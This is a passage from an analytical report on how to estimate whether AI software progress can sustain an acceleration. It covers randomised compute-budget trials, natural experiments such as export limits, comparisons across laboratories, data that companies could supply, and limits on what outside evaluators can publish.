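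Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments. One would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can search for better algorithms using little compute, so compute is less of a bottleneck. The other would measure how much software progress comes from data, by changing the data while keeping the algorithm the same.

Suppose the old algorithm with the old data needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss. The new algorithm alone lowers this to 40, the new data alone to 50, and both together to 15. The new data then account for 37% of the reduction in compute on a log scale if introduced first, and 52% if introduced last. A single figure for the share due to data therefore needs a stated order, or a separate term for how the two improvements interact.

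The comparison is valid only if each method is equally well tuned at every scale, and researchers rarely tune old methods that carefully. Applying the result to frontier models also requires either a very long extrapolation or, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their budgets kept growing. If budgets had stayed the same, researchers might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Retraining models with past methods can't show what researchers would find on a fixed budget.

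### Giving research teams different budgets

Ho and Whitfill also suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they innovate. Researchers with more compute would then not be systematically more talented or working on more promising ideas.

Suppose two teams have equal staff and start from the same training method, but one has four times as much compute for experiments. Each has six months to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. An independent group then retrains a model with each team's final method. The team with less compute has raised efficiency by 0.20 log points (22%) and the other by 0.30 (35%). Discovery was 1.5 times as fast with four times the compute, so the elasticity is

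ln(0.30/0.20) / ln(4) = 0.405/1.386 = 0.29.

An elasticity of 0.29 means that doubling the compute would make discovery about 22% faster. In the Jones law, this elasticity is λ multiplied by compute's weight, so a weight of two-thirds would make λ 0.44. The better-funded team has also already found more of the easy ideas, but correcting for that with β = 0.5 raises the elasticity only to 0.31. The result covers only the part of a_C that works through experiments, since extra compute can also go into larger training runs.

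One pair of teams would not be enough, because a single lucky idea can decide a six-month contest. If the logarithm of each team's speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 due to luck, the standard error of the elasticity from one pair is 0.5 × √2/1.386, or 0.51. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 26 pairs, or seven with a 16-fold difference in compute. Swapping the budgets halfway through would cancel differences in skill, but teams would carry ideas over from the first half.

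Random budgets could also help show whether researchers need more compute in total or more experiments close to the size of the final model, a question Whitfill and Wu left open. One group would get four times the compute. A second group would get the same increase, but its target model would also take four times as much compute to train. Both groups should speed up equally if researchers need more total compute, but the second group should not speed up at all if they need more near-full-size experiments.

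Varying staff across teams while holding compute equal would give labour's exponent, provided the teams don't share ideas. If they do, their results will differ less, and the estimated exponents for labour and compute will both be too low. A six-month trial would also provide little evidence about discoveries that take years or depend on a whole laboratory's work.

As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomly varies labour and compute as an expensive experiment that laboratories could run. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

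The survey would probably not show how well labour and compute substitute for each other. If the two have equal weight and doubling both doubles progress, doubling one alone would raise progress by 33% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. Managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish these cases. A tenfold increase in one input would raise progress by factors of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which are much easier to tell apart, but few managers have experienced such a change.

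The closest experiment so far, which METR published in July 2026, varied spending on AI agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and returns diminished much more slowly.

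This suggests that extra inference soon stops helping on this task. But the agents' curve comes from a single run, and their costs combine inference with chips for experiments, so the test can't give a separate exponent for either. NanoGPT is also a small model that people had already optimised heavily.

### Shocks from outside

Chip shortages, export limits and delayed grid connections can serve as natural experiments because they change a laboratory's compute. Suppose a late grid connection leaves one laboratory with 30% less research compute than a similar one for a year, and its algorithms improve 10% more slowly. The elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to research compute is then ln(0.9)/ln(0.7), or about 0.30. This calculation assumes that the delay affected progress only through compute, and that the likelihood of a delay did not depend on how well the laboratory's research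 was going.

A laboratory whose power connection is late can weaken the comparison by taking compute from its customers instead of its researchers. If its research compute falls by only 5%, an elasticity of 0.30 implies a slowdown of 1.5%, which is too small to detect in existing data. An analyst therefore has to know the laboratory's research compute as well as the power it expected.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data center projects that developers cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 because of local opposition. A cancellation reduces compute only from the date the site would have opened, which may be years later, and the developer may find another site by then.

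A worldwide chip shortage affects every laboratory, so the comparison has to be between more exposed and less exposed laboratories. Laboratories may have secured chips in advance because they expected rapid progress, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the effect of compute.

Export limits provide a clearer contrast, since the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. But Chinese laboratories had reason to expect the limits to last and to look for methods that save compute. They could also read research published elsewhere. Compute-saving methods and outside research would both make compute look less important than it is. Stockpiled or smuggled chips would have the same effect if the analyst assumed the limits had fully worked.

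### Comparing laboratories whose inputs grew at different rates

Suppose staff grow equally fast at two laboratories for several years, while compute grows by 1.4 log points a year at the first and 0.7 at the second. Efficiency grows by 1.2 log points a year at the first and 0.8 at the second. The difference in efficiency growth divided by the difference in compute growth is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

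Ideas get harder to find over several years, so this figure, 0.57, is compute's weight times r instead of λ. Since r = λ/β, dividing the 0.29 from the team experiment by 0.57 gives a β of about 0.5. A short experiment and a long comparison together could therefore separate λ from β.

The comparison assumes that nothing else made one laboratory's efficiency grow faster. The separate constants in Whitfill and Wu's regression remove permanent differences between laboratories, such as a consistently better research culture, but not the effect of hiring a brilliant team halfway through the period. Successful research also attracts investors, who pay for more chips. If compute grew faster for that reason, the estimate will be too high.

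Copying between laboratories can bias the estimate downward. If every laboratory adopts its rivals' methods within a few months, efficiency will grow at about the same rate everywhere, however much compute each has. The estimate could then be near zero even if all the ideas came from the laboratories with the most compute. To avoid this, an analyst would have to record where each improvement originated. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether advances come mostly from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same researchers over and over. The two explanations overlap because the best-funded laboratories also hire many of the best researchers.

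### The data that companies could supply

All four designs would be easier with figures that companies already hold. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a list of data requests, limited to what they thought companies could share. Three of the requests are especially important for estimating feedback.

**Training compute for models released since 2024** would allow new estimates of efficiency growth. It would also help to have figures for the compute used after the main training run, and measurements of efficiency at several scales.

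**Research spending by input** would show how fast effort is growing and how much weight to give each input. The list of requested data includes spending on experimental compute and on inference, broken down by research area and over time, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior staff. It also includes companies' total research spending, with their own price index.

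**Uplift per unit of capability** is the rise in research effort when a slightly better model replaces the current one. A randomised trial is the preferred way to measure it. For example, some engineers might get Claude Opus 4.8 and others Claude Opus 4.7, which scores one point lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Such a trial might not need to be large. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15% more research effort per index point. If staff account for a third of effort, they would have to become 1.52 times as productive (1.15³). If the logarithm of engineers' output has a standard deviation of 0.6, about 25 engineers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. Detecting a 9% gain would take about 600 per group. The result could still be misleading if engineers with the better model ran more experiments and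 left less compute for the others, or if the trial measured lines of code instead of useful research.

Staff surveys are cheaper, but METR found that one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended more respondents and finer answer options, and asked the company to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

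### Which figure would help most

Tadepalli calculated how much knowing the value of each input to his model would reduce uncertainty about whether software progress can sustain an acceleration. He measured uncertainty as the variance of a yes-or-no outcome across random draws. The last column lists data that could help measure each input.

| Input | Uncertainty removed by learning it alone | Useful data |
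|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% | Compute needed to reach fixed performance |
| Growth of research effort | 11% | Staff and spending by input |
| How research work is spread over short and long tasks | 2% | Research tasks and their lengths |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2% | Trials with random budgets |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% | Training compute for each model |
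| Growth of the time horizon | less than 1% | Public test results |

Learning the last five together would remove 24% of the variance. Before anything is learned, 49% of draws lead to acceleration. Removing 45% of the variance would leave, on average, about as much uncertainty as there is when one outcome has an 84% chance. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

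On this evidence, training compute should come first among the three requests and research spending second. But training compute measures the efficiency of making AI, while Tadepalli's model depends mainly on the efficiency of running it. A company could provide data on that efficiency by giving its successive models one fixed test and reporting how much inference compute each needed to reach the same score.

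The ranking also depends on the range assumed for each input. Tadepalli lets the growth of research effort vary only from 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year, but counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector would put it at 0.21. Extending the range down to 0.21 would raise the standard deviation of effort on a log scale from 0.17 to 0.49, above the 0.40 for efficiency. Research spending could then matter at least as much as training compute.

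The ranking omits uplift because it isn't one of the model's inputs. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on uplift and call it the hardest of their three quantities to measure. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't represent the bottleneck that trials with random budgets address. The 2% for substitution therefore doesn't mean those trials would be of little use.

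### What companies withhold and what evaluators can publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Both top-ranked requests are at least partly for commercially sensitive information. Instead of publishing this material, Anthropic gives outside evaluators access to its records and lets them publish their conclusions.

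In a letter of 4 December to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the cuts to METR's report on the same commercial grounds. White declined to give the committee the unredacted version, but accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But it could not always describe what was redacted, because some descriptions would have revealed the sensitive information.

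Disclosure rules like these don't account for every omission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with several companies, says that METR removed some interesting supporting details without noting each removal, after judging subjectively which ones mattered to its conclusions. It also says that the need for good working relationships with companies affected how METR designed the pilot, which let them leave quietly.

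An evaluator with access could calculate r and publish only the result. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator's choices of period, inputs and weights, which can determine whether r is above 1. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

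Published summaries can also be too coarse to reuse. Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only aggregate shares, so Tadepalli could not use the data to estimate how quickly the human share of research is shrinking.

Estimating r takes less information than companies may fear, because the estimate depends on growth rates and spending shares, not absolute amounts. A company could set its research compute, staff and efficiency to 100 in a base year and publish only the later values. Rivals would not learn how many chips it had, but they would learn how quickly its algorithms were improving, which is one of the things Anthropic asked METR to leave out.
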